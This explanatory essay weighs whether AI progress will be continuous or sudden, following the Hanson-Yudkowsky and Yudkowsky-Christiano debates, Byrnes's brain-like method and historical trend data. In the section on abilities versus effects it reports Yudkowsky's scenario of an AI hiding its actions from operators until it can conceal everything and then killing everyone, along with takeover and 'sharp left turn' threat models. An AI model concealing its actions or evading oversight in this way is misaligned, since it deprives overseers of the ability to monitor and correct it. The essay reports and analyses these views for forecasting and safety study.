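# Is AI progress continuous? What the structure of general intelligence and of technology implies

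## The question and its terms

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether its progress will be continuous. Some expect AI systems to keep improving roughly along current trends, with each new system somewhat better than the last. Others expect that at some point a single advance will carry AI far past everything before it. The systems in dispute do not exist yet, so both sides rely heavily on the history of other technologies and on ideas about what intelligence is.

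The history contains both patterns. In 1942 a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Whether this reaction sustains itself depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the team built thirty test piles that could not sustain a reaction before it finished the one that could. On 2 December a physicist drew the last control rod out of that pile a little at a time. After each pull, neutron activity rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. After the last pull it kept rising for 28 minutes, until Fermi ordered a safety rod back in.

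One neutron leads to *k* neutrons, those lead to *k*², and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total number of neutrons is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 for a *k* of 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. When *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit and the reaction keeps itself going. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of about 1.0006. On the first day it produced half a watt, hardly more than an almost-critical pile would have, but its reaction could grow by itself. Ten days later the team ran it at 200 watts, and went no higher only because radiation would have endangered people in and around the building.

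*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical trends by the research group AI Impacts, covers the Royal Navy's largest ships from 1637 to 1876. Their size grew in many uneven steps, but no step equalled a century of earlier growth. Chess programs are a clearer example of continuous progress, since the rating of the best one never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The Eiffel Tower, by contrast, beat the old height record by roughly 10,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

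### What can be continuous

A *metric* is a number that people use to track a technology, such as a ship's tonnage, a chess rating or an AI system's score on a fixed set of test questions. A *trend* is a rule that fits a metric's past values and that forecasters extend into the future, such as growth by the same percentage every year. Progress is *continuous* when each new system is only somewhat better than the last on the metric. A *discontinuity* is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and its size is measured in those years.

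Both words therefore need a metric and a trend to mean anything. For example, AI Impacts estimates that the Great Eastern, an enormous iron steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, if size is assumed to grow by a constant percentage. But the percentage had itself been rising, and against a curve that allows for this, the ship was 11 or 13 years early.

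The choice of metric matters just as much, as Fermi's pile shows. The team measured neutron activity at the pile's centre after adding each layer. Activity rose slowly for many layers and then shot up near the end, which made it hard to predict from the graph when the pile would go critical. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official report on the bomb project, describes the team's solution. They plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the activity. This ratio fell along a straight line, and the pile would go critical at the layer where the line reached zero. Fermi could predict that point days ahead, almost to the brick. Both graphs used the same measurements, but Fermi knew which ratio to plot because he had a theory of chain reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, which is a large part of why the argument about AI has lasted so long.

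The value *k* = 1 is a *threshold*, a level below which a gradual change has little effect and above which it has a large one. A smooth cause can therefore have an abrupt result. People in this debate often fail to distinguish continuity in the underlying technology (one more layer of graphite), in a measured ability (the neutron trace), and in the effect on the world. Any of these can be smooth while another jumps. Penicillin was a new kind of drug and cures syphilis, yet AI Impacts found no break in the trend of American deaths from the disease equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The long-range gun with which Germany shelled Paris in 1918 threw its shells 42 kilometres up, a 227-year jump in the altitude record by the same measure, but it had very little effect on the war.

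For AI, the gap to watch is between ability and effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the dispute, describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal about a benchmark that seems to be improving. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The right metric, if found later, would show the same tripling in both years. Effects can also lag behind ability, because laws and habits may keep an ability from wide use long after it exists.

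Continuous progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten remarked in another post that the slope of Mount Everest is continuous, but you would not want to ski down it. The post was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. In the model, AI well beyond human ability follows within another year. None of this requires a jump, but most governments would still find four years a very short time.

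### How developers make today's AI systems

The leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers train a network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other material. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation slightly more likely. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers then train the network on tasks such as mathematics problems and programming jobs. A person or an automatic check grades each attempt, and the procedure reinforces the behaviour that led to good grades. The finished system also uses computation each time it runs, and it often does better on hard problems when it can use more.

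People who track AI progress follow three inputs. *Computation* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a system. *Algorithms* are the methods, and people often measure progress in them by how much less computation a newer method needs for the same result. *Data* covers the amount and quality of what the system learns from, including the tasks in later training.

Some inputs to AI progress can change more suddenly than others. A company can buy as much computation as it can afford, in any quantity, so the industry's total is unlikely to jump from one month to the next. A new idea, however, can come suddenly. Even growth in computation can look sudden from outside, because developers release models only occasionally. For example, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had about a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. A chart of only those two models would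 show a jump, regardless of what happened inside the company between the releases.

An *improvement path* is a distinct line of work that can make AI systems better, such as more computation, better data, or a new architecture (the plan by which the network's parts connect). The number of paths and how much each can add matter a great deal. A breakthrough on one path barely shows in the total if there are hundreds that each add a little, but it is noticeable if there are only two or three.

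### The dispute since 2008

The argument in its present form began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" refers to an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve those same tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had any chance. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted to use computers to build better computer tools faster, saw early how to do it, and had skilled people. But the team lost most of its funding in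 the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's laboratory was the wrong comparison. Unlike the laboratory, human brains took over the world, and he attributed the difference to how strongly each success fed into the next. On that view, an AI that can work on its own design is more like human brains than like the laboratory. Hanson expected change to take decades or longer, while Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

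Hanson also expected AI to begin with simulations of individual human brains. AI came from machine learning instead, so the case for gradual progress had to be restated. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did this in February 2018 in *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" usually means the period when AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence. Christiano (2018) argued that it would probably be slow, because a slightly worse version of anything is easier to build and so tends to come first.

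Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. World output now takes about 25 years to double, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, faster than any large economy has sustained for long. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change on record, and many writers have since replaced "slow" with "continuous".

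In late 2021 Yudkowsky, Christiano and several colleagues debated the question on a chat server and then published the transcripts. Yudkowsky's examples included nuclear bombs and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, while Christiano's included chess engines, ships and the growth of the world economy. A review on Astral Codex Ten used an old name for this habit, "reference class tennis", because AI can be compared with so many things that anyone can find examples to support the conclusion they want. Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress, still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

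### What hangs on the answer

Whether AI progress is continuous affects how much warning people will get. If AI passes through a stage in which it is nearly as capable as people and already disrupting the economy, researchers can test their safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments can see what is coming. If it skips that stage, the methods have to work the first time. People who expect continuity therefore have reason to put more effort into institutions and policy, while those who expect a jump have reason to put more into getting the technical details right in advance.

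The other question is whether one developer could get far ahead of the rest. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the others. One is "lumpy" design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks of information narrow the gap, because rivals copy the leader. A discontinuity is the extreme case of lumpiness, and whoever finds the crucial idea first may be the only developer who has it.

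Continuity makes a runaway leader less likely but does not rule one out. If a metric doubles every three months, a developer nine months ahead of its rivals leads by a factor of eight, even with no jumps in progress. Whether the leader pulls away then depends largely on *recursive self-improvement*, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and on how much of the economy that loop requires. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers several such loops. A loop that also has to improve the chips would spread power among the countries that make them, including the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A loop that needs the whole industrial base would spread power more widely still.

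Breaking the problem into parts helps move the discussion beyond trading examples. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* first asks how often technologies jump in general, and then what might make AGI an exception. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle about any intellectual task a person can. The paper calls the general rate "quite low" and finds the arguments for an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so.

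The most important supposed exception is that general intelligence has a *simple core*, a small set of mechanisms that lets a mind perform well in very many domains, including new ones. If it does, discovering that core could be the AI equivalent of *k* passing 1 in a nuclear chain reaction. The general rate, drawn from technologies such as ships and explosives, is evidence about AI only if breakthroughs in different fields come about in similar ways. The answers to these two questions largely determine how many improvement paths there are and how much each can add, and therefore whether sustained effort produces a steady stream of small gains or large gains separated by long waits. We need to know this to judge whether a trend that has held for ten years on some AI metric is likely to hold for the next two.

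## The case for sudden jumps: a simple core of general intelligence

Some people who forecast AI believe that general intelligence does have a simple core, and that AI will jump when somebody finds it. This is the *simple-core view*. Its best-known defenders are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and their colleague Rob Bensinger. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who starts from neuroscience, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The argument runs roughly like this:

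1. The mechanism that makes a mind general is small and coherent, even if the mind itself is very large.
2. An AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the ability, and far less than 95% of the effect on the world.
3. The decisive improvement may therefore lie on a single improvement path, and a small group may find it.
4. Trends from before that discovery then give little warning of what comes after it.

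In the 2021 debate with Christiano and others, Yudkowsky said that the human brain is large, but the structure that explains why it works is much smaller, and that a small structure can apply to problems far from the ones that shaped it. Defenders of this view use "general" fairly loosely. Bensinger, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, uses "general intelligence" for whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, although evolution never selected for skill at it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition, and wish somebody did, in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

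The reference article *general intelligence* illustrates how one mechanism could make a mind better at very different tasks. An ancient Greek would have seen little in common between steering a ship and working at an anvil, but both involve breaking a long task into smaller practised pieces and correcting one's movements along the way. If human brains do these two things better than other primates' brains, humans will make better sailors and better smiths without having evolved for either trade. The article presents this as a huge simplification and leaves open how many such mechanisms there are. The defenders' main evidence that they exist is that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, yet only humans have built rockets.

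In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares describes a "sharp left turn" that he expects, when AI systems start to work very well in domains far from their training and can then reshape the world. He expects their good behaviour not to carry over in the same way, which is much of the reason MIRI cares about the question. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* contains a starker version, in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. That post carries a disclaimer that it does not represent Yudkowsky or Soares, whose own argument needs only a threshold.

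### 95% of the technology is not 95% of the effect

Christiano's case for gradual progress starts from the claim that a slightly worse version of any AI will come first. Yudkowsky mostly accepts this. He said in 2021 that every development is continuous on some level, and that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed in Chicago an hour before the critical one. But he denies that the results of the slightly worse version must be only slightly smaller. There can be a threshold between a design and the abilities it produces, or between those abilities and their effects.

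Suppose a job takes 100 steps in a row and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 0.6% of such jobs. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Small improvements in the design would have taken the AI from useless to very useful for an employer. But the number of steps in a row that the AI has an even chance of completing without a mistake goes from 14 to 69 to 693, so anyone who plotted that number would have had plenty of notice.

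Yudkowsky's examples of how an AI's abilities turn into effects are mostly about obstacles. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely shortens the wait for a first dose, because official procedures take up most of that time. He therefore expects the world economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI can get round such obstacles by itself, and he expects that AI to kill everyone.

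His historical cases include the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaFold 2. The Wrights built prototypes before their 1903 aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaFold, the AI company DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was not good enough to replace other ways of finding those shapes, but AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing them. Its performance shocked people in the field, though many of its ingredients had precedents in AI.

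The Wright brothers and Bitcoin are much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view that abilities appear suddenly than for his view that their effects do. The first flight lasted twelve seconds, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the debate, pointed out that on Christiano's view aircraft made a big difference to travel only after decades of investment. Bitcoin was worth next to nothing in its first year. If AI follows these precedents, something will work for the first time on a particular day and then improve for years in public view. Cotra added that Christiano thinks that day has already come for AI. Yudkowsky's best reply comes from elsewhere in the debate, where he argued that nobody could make the Wrights' aeroplane a hundred times more powerful by buying more of the same parts, but a developer with a working artificial mind could make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred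 times as many chips.

AlphaFold 2 is harder for people who expect continuous progress to explain away. Christiano agreed that it was a very large gain from a small amount of work, as was the Transformer, the 2017 network architecture behind today's language models, at least for translation. But he expected such gains to get harder to find, so that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea that helped as much as quadrupling the computation. Yudkowsky expected more gains as big as the Transformer. This is one of the few places where they made different predictions about ordinary AI research, before anything dramatic happens.

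Bensinger objected to using historical trends at all. Suppose there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as a person on modest hardware. Whether it exists is a fact about computation, and he saw no reason why a universe that contains it would also have more sudden jumps in bridge length. He argued that the quality of a technology's first version depends mostly on how that technology works. Someone estimating what the first general AI will be like should therefore look at human minds and current AI systems, and ten thousand smooth trends in other fields should barely change their estimate.

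Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, replied that those trends do carry information, because they sample the ideas people have already explored, including in computer science. When thousands of people are searching, one idea rarely produces an enormous gain. Bensinger is right that the algorithm could exist even if bridges grow smoothly. But a forecaster still has to estimate how likely somebody is to find it all at once, which is hard without some record of how often people find things like it.

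### Byrnes's version

Byrnes (2025) gives the most specific recent version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks that large language models will never become AGI, however much training or supporting software developers add. In his view, they lack the simple core of intelligence, and people get results from them by using large amounts of computation and tedious engineering instead. He expects a different method, one that learns more like a brain, probably in 5 to 25 years.

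Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same layered structure. On his account, the cortex starts out more or less random and learns everything from vision to language with one procedure. Nobody knows what the procedure is, but the whole brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and people have used that design, without modification, to invent farming and computers. A person can work out how to operate an unfamiliar robot within a few hours. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to do the same, without a separate engineering project for each job.

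He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a system from nothing to human level, with about a thousandth of the computation that language models were using in 2022. Once the method first does something impressive, he estimates that it would take between zero and 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In the scenario *AI 2027*, this takes millions of person-years. He puts the calendar time between the two points at two years at most, and at the low end a single training run passes both in the same week. Unlike Yudkowsky's older story, his does not require AI to improve itself.

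Byrnes expects so little work in between because he thinks a method that did not rely on imitation would impress people only after its developers had solved the hard part. Language models became impressive early because they learn to imitate human text, which already contains a vast amount of ability, but Byrnes thinks imitation also limits them to about the level of existing human knowledge. A method that did not imitate people would have to build up its understanding from scratch, and would look useless for a long time. Whatever prevented it from surpassing people would also prevent it from using language or doing worthwhile research at all. Once its developers had solved that problem, they could go on to add speed, size and copies. Byrnes cannot think of a bottleneck that would let the system be clearly impressive and still hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years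 of work, and he challenges people who expect a smooth transition to name one.

One objection is that somebody would have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, and argues that a simple idea can take a long time to find. For decades, researchers were confused about causal inference, or working out from data what causes what, until Judea Pearl and others developed a simple and elegant framework.

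His post is less useful to anyone who thinks that language models will reach superintelligence first. He believes they never will, but he does not argue for this in the post and admits he could be wrong. He expected everyone to find out quite soon whether he was right. As an example of what AGI could do, he describes founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, which he judged to be far beyond the AI of 2025.

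In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes looked for support in the history of language models, relying heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). That study started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In its small-scale experiments, key innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated that other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Byrnes concludes that the Transformer was one very large step, and that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have probably added less than a further factor of 10. On this view, researchers get close to a method's limit fairly quickly. If the next method is similar, it will improve quickly, without a long series of small gains to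 slow it down.

Byrnes does not think this is very strong evidence, and he says he has no experience training language models. He also attributes much of the progress to better data and hardware-specific engineering. He expects these to matter less for the new method, because it would need little computation and no store of human text, but nobody has seen the method yet.

### What the defenders concede

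Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had focused on self-improvement in his 2008 debate with Hanson because it was his strongest answer, and that he had missed the more boring possibility that people could make rapid progress without it by running fairly simple methods on thousands of chips. He counts this against Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress as well as against his own foresight. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was questioning him, concluded that since one surprise had already made self-improvement less central than Yudkowsky expected, another could do the same to other parts of his picture.

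Yudkowsky also allows that gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, may follow a smoother path than evolution did. It learns shallow patterns from huge datasets very quickly, which gives AI some abilities that humans reached by deeper means. He finds it plausible that general intelligence will first appear in something much less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, so the first general AI might be weaker than a person. He also said that investment of more than $50 billion in a single model would be slight evidence for Christiano's view over his own, and that $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence.

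Since 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares have been careful about what the core is. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the book's supplement, answers its title question "Probably." They write that the brains of human ancestors got slightly bigger and better one step at a time, and that a giant gap in results opened up anyway. Nobody knows which change mattered, they say. It may have been communication, or many abilities that each had to become good enough. For AI the missing piece might be long-term memory. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) they suggest that it may take a little more scale, one algorithmic invention, or four more breakthroughs, and add that "Nobody knows." They also do not share Byrnes's confidence about language models. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* they call the answer unclear and point out that researchers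 keep finding ways around old limitations.

The suggestion about scale is the easiest to compare with what has happened. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzees'. The figures in the supplement's notes imply that networks grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That is equivalent to five or six successive increases as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. The systems became far more useful, but no single step put one of them as far ahead of the rest as humans are ahead of other animals. The threshold may lie at a larger scale.

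Yudkowsky and Soares think a very fast takeoff is "decently likely", but their main thesis, that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it, requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. A possible threshold matters to them mainly as a reason to act early, because there may be little time left once AI is slightly better than people at everything.

### If researchers can approach the core by degrees

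Even if the core of general intelligence is as small as the argument's defenders think, progress might not be sudden, because rough versions of the core might partly work. They might learn slowly, need enormous amounts of computation, or handle only some domains.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that language models have a simple core too, and that a 30-page guide could convey much of it, yet it took many years of research to get from the idea to current systems. He expects early versions of a brain-like method to be inefficient. They might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks. Developers would probably combine these versions with language models and train them on human data to get returns sooner, and the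 result might merge into existing trends. He expects that more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

If Greenblatt is right, the core could still be small, but most of the conclusions drawn from that would no longer follow. Having 19 of 20 insights might not give 95% of the ability, but it would give some, and that would attract money and imitators. A small group could still have the original idea, but it would struggle to keep its lead because the rough versions would work best for whoever had the most chips. Forecasters would get some warning if they were measuring the right ability. Effects on the world could still be sudden, because an AI might cross a threshold in concealment or self-improvement even if its abilities had grown gradually.

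How much warning they would get depends on how long the rough stage lasts. Yudkowsky complains that Christiano treats "before" as "five years before" when it could just as well mean five days. Yudkowsky imagines developers giving a weak general AI a hundred times as many chips, which requires no new idea but does require that the chips be available. If the first version runs on one gaming card, anyone with a modest budget can rent a hundred more the same day, and the rough stage ends almost immediately. If the first version already fills the largest data centre in the world, the next hundredfold increase takes years of construction. The argument therefore depends more on Byrnes's guess about computation than on his claim about simplicity, and Byrnes bases that guess largely on opinions about what the brain computes.

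A jump doesn't require a simple core either. General intelligence might need a dozen unrelated abilities that each have to be good enough, and the last to arrive could still cause a sudden change. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that memory could be such an ability. But whoever supplied the missing ability would also need the other eleven, so the jump would more likely come from a large company than from a few people with a clever idea. Forecasters could track those eleven as they improved and still not know when the twelfth would arrive.

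## The case for continuity: many small improvements by many people

If rough versions of a technology work at all, somebody will usually build and sell them before anyone builds a good one. Defenders of the *many-improvements view* start from this premise and expect AI to become powerful through many advances, most of them small, made by many people. Christiano and Hanson are the best known defenders. Katja Grace, who started AI Impacts, relies more on the historical record, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agrees with Christiano.

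Hanson's case for continuity depends on what intelligence consists of, while Christiano's is mostly about what happens when many people compete for a large prize. Christiano has said that Hanson's further claims, such as that intelligence is messy and has many parts, distract from the strongest argument, and that he disagrees with many of them.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument depends on the premise that a slightly worse version is easier to make and so comes first. It also requires that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owner almost as much military power. By the time anybody builds the incredibly intelligent one, its predecessors will already have transformed the world.

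Developers have a financial incentive to build those predecessors. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and to earn six months of enormous profits. If one developer skips that step, a rival can earn those profits instead.

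This reasoning depends on two empirical claims. The first is that valuable things take a lot of work, so a small idea rarely has a big effect until people have put much more effort into it. The second is that larger rewards draw more workers, who find the easy improvements early. Christiano thinks the result is an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. He is surprised when research spending produces something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked because it worked well.

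Some arguments for a jump look weaker if a slightly worse AI is already in use. One such argument is that a developer that has spent years on one human-level AI could run a huge number of copies almost immediately. AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. Someone who writes a better audio player can copy it to every computer, but each copy replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it is hard to see how it could create one.

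A technology that is the first of its kind is a harder case, because there is no worse version to improve on. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had built up to that size from albatross-sized aeroplanes. AI Impacts replies that the metrics on which new technologies start high tend to be ones nobody cares about. It argues that if the first AGI had a new ability that could revolutionise the economy, it would also cause a jump in something people already track, such as how well they turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare. The group admits that it may not have looked properly at how very broad metrics respond to unusual technologies, which is the kind of case that matters here.

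### Innovations and industries

In one session of the 2021 debate, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky nearly agreed on what they disagreed about. Yudkowsky asked whether AGI would be more like an innovation or more like a performance metric over a large industry, and Christiano accepted the distinction. An innovation is a surprising idea from a few people, and it usually has little effect at first. If it had obviously been worth a lot, more people would have been working on it. As people improve it, it matters more and becomes an industry where thousands of people make improvements at a fairly predictable rate.

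Programs that play the board game Go show how large the surprises can be. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A successor that learned without human games was much stronger. Christiano first estimated that it was about five years ahead of the trend. He then recalculated in Elo points, the unit of chess and Go ratings. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the new system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After discounting for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5".

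Christiano's explanation is that hardly anyone had been investing in Go. A single programmer had often written the best program, and then a large laboratory arrived with far more money and computation. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where many people were already working, he saw slow, laborious progress without big jumps.

Yudkowsky objected that anybody can tell such a story afterwards. He did not remember AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to beat the professionals. Forecasters with good track records gave AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Christiano replied that he and others had made the same arguments about Go at the time. Even if he is right, a forecaster who knows that neglected fields can jump still doesn't know which of them will.

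He claims that AI has already become an industry. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the boom in neural networks, was an innovation that changed people's views very quickly. By 2021 companies were raising tens of billions of dollars, and new ideas were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. He thought the field's roadmap was less clear than the semiconductor industry's only because the field was smaller.

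Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected AI to be like computers, cars, rockets, solar panels "or basically anything else", while Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the most extreme plausible comparison for AI. Even nuclear weapons took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that already accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

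### When the premise is true and the conclusion false

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the original essay a week earlier, Yudkowsky's main objection was that with enough effort one can nearly always find some sense in which a slightly worse version came first, but that sense may not be the relevant one. For example, a slightly worse AI may have existed without producing the exciting result that persuaded a board to spend $100 million on scaling.

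Christiano answered that whatever the dangerous system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, though he had no strong view about whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the technology. He argued that if an AI can improve itself to overwhelming ability in a day, an AI that could do it in a month existed years earlier and would have got there first.

The following week he suggested plotting how long each new AI would need to do this. He guessed that the time might halve every year. At that rate, an AI that needs a month would arrive about five years before one that needs a day, and an AI that needs two years would arrive about 13 years before one that needs two hours. In both cases, the slower AI would finish long before anyone could build the faster one.

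Cotra identified where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree. Today's systems might never get there by themselves, which would make the time they need infinite. Yudkowsky thinks that when this time becomes finite, it will immediately be fairly short, while Christiano thinks it will start out long and keep falling. This is Fermi's threshold again, although his pile grew slowly enough after crossing it for him to stop the reaction. Nobody has measured the equivalent time for any AI, so the only evidence is indirect.

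Yudkowsky also doubts that rewards reliably draw people to valuable opportunities, which he thinks they miss all the time. For example, he thinks sensible investors would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secrets" for things that people could know but hardly anybody does. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano needs the path to AGI to contain no secrets, so that nobody can spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. Yudkowsky can imagine a trillion dollars going into AI research while the system that matters is a strange prototype outside the main line of work.

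Much of this argument depends on how broadly one defines a field. Few people were building aeroplanes in 1903, but many were trying to improve transport. Similarly, thousands of researchers now work on language models, and far fewer on the brain-like method that Byrnes expects. If that method is a separate field, Christiano's rule allows a jump there.

Christiano replies that if the world could end out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. Yudkowsky attributes their absence to the same official obstacles he expects to hold back growth. Christiano accepts some of this for houses and medicine, but he expects growth to begin elsewhere, in computer chips, robots, solar panels, mining equipment and factories.

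### Four years before one

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. The intervals must not overlap, because otherwise every one-year doubling would automatically be part of a four-year one. His view can be tested by whether growth follows this order. Astral Codex Ten notes that he also expects an eight-year doubling (about 9% growth a year) before the first two-year doubling (about 41% a year).

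Neither doubling has happened, and at the end of 2026 nothing in the growth figures looks like the start of one.

The test is therefore getting harder to pass if superintelligence arrives soon. In the four-year interval that began at the start of 2025, output grew around 3% a year for the first two years, so it would have to grow by nearly 40% in each of the next two to double by the end of 2028. Over an interval that starts in 2027, output would have to grow only about 19% a year to double, but that interval ends in 2030. If AI could double the economy in a single year before then, Christiano would probably be wrong, even if every AI system had been only slightly better than the one before.

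In 2021 he also named some things he did not expect before a four-year doubling, except perhaps at its very beginning. They included AI that could pass a competently run Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a person, and automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. AI agents can now run many such experiments from start to finish, and growth in world output has not sped up. Unless a four-year doubling is just beginning, this counts against his forecast.

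Christiano said that a large mismatch between what AI seems technically able to do and what it gets done would be evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Slow growth of the AI industry would be too, because Christiano forecast that it would grow "to absurd levels quite fast". The industry has grown enormously since then, as he expected. The mismatch is harder to judge, partly because he admitted he had no good way to define it.

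He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start using it. Developers would get the benefit of several generations of systems at once. This has not happened so far, since the leading developers use their own AI heavily, but a long ban that ended abruptly might still have a similar effect.

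A sudden rise in spending could have the same effect. Christiano said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Even without a jump of this kind, he expects very fast change. He thought it natural for AI's output to double every year for several years, and then, as AI took over the work of improving AI, to double in six months, then three, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into one year. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but people would have little time to respond once it began.

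### Hanson's case for content

Hanson summarised his argument in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after debating Yudkowsky in person. He thinks the main question is how "chunky" the undiscovered architectural insights are, meaning insights into a mind's general design rather than the particular things it knows. A team that found a powerful enough one could build an AI that found the next one faster than everybody else combined, and the AI might soon know more than the rest of the world. Hanson thinks insights that powerful are quite rare. His argument does not depend on there being a slightly worse version.

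He relies first on research into innovation, which attributes most of the value to many small advances. More general innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he expects it to need more of this support than almost anything else. He also thinks the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the most disruptive events in human history, had their effect by helping innovations spread faster.

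His other evidence came from AI. Older researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, the AI system whose design Yudkowsky most admired. Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle was how little the program knew, since the more one knows, the faster one can learn. Most of AI's successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

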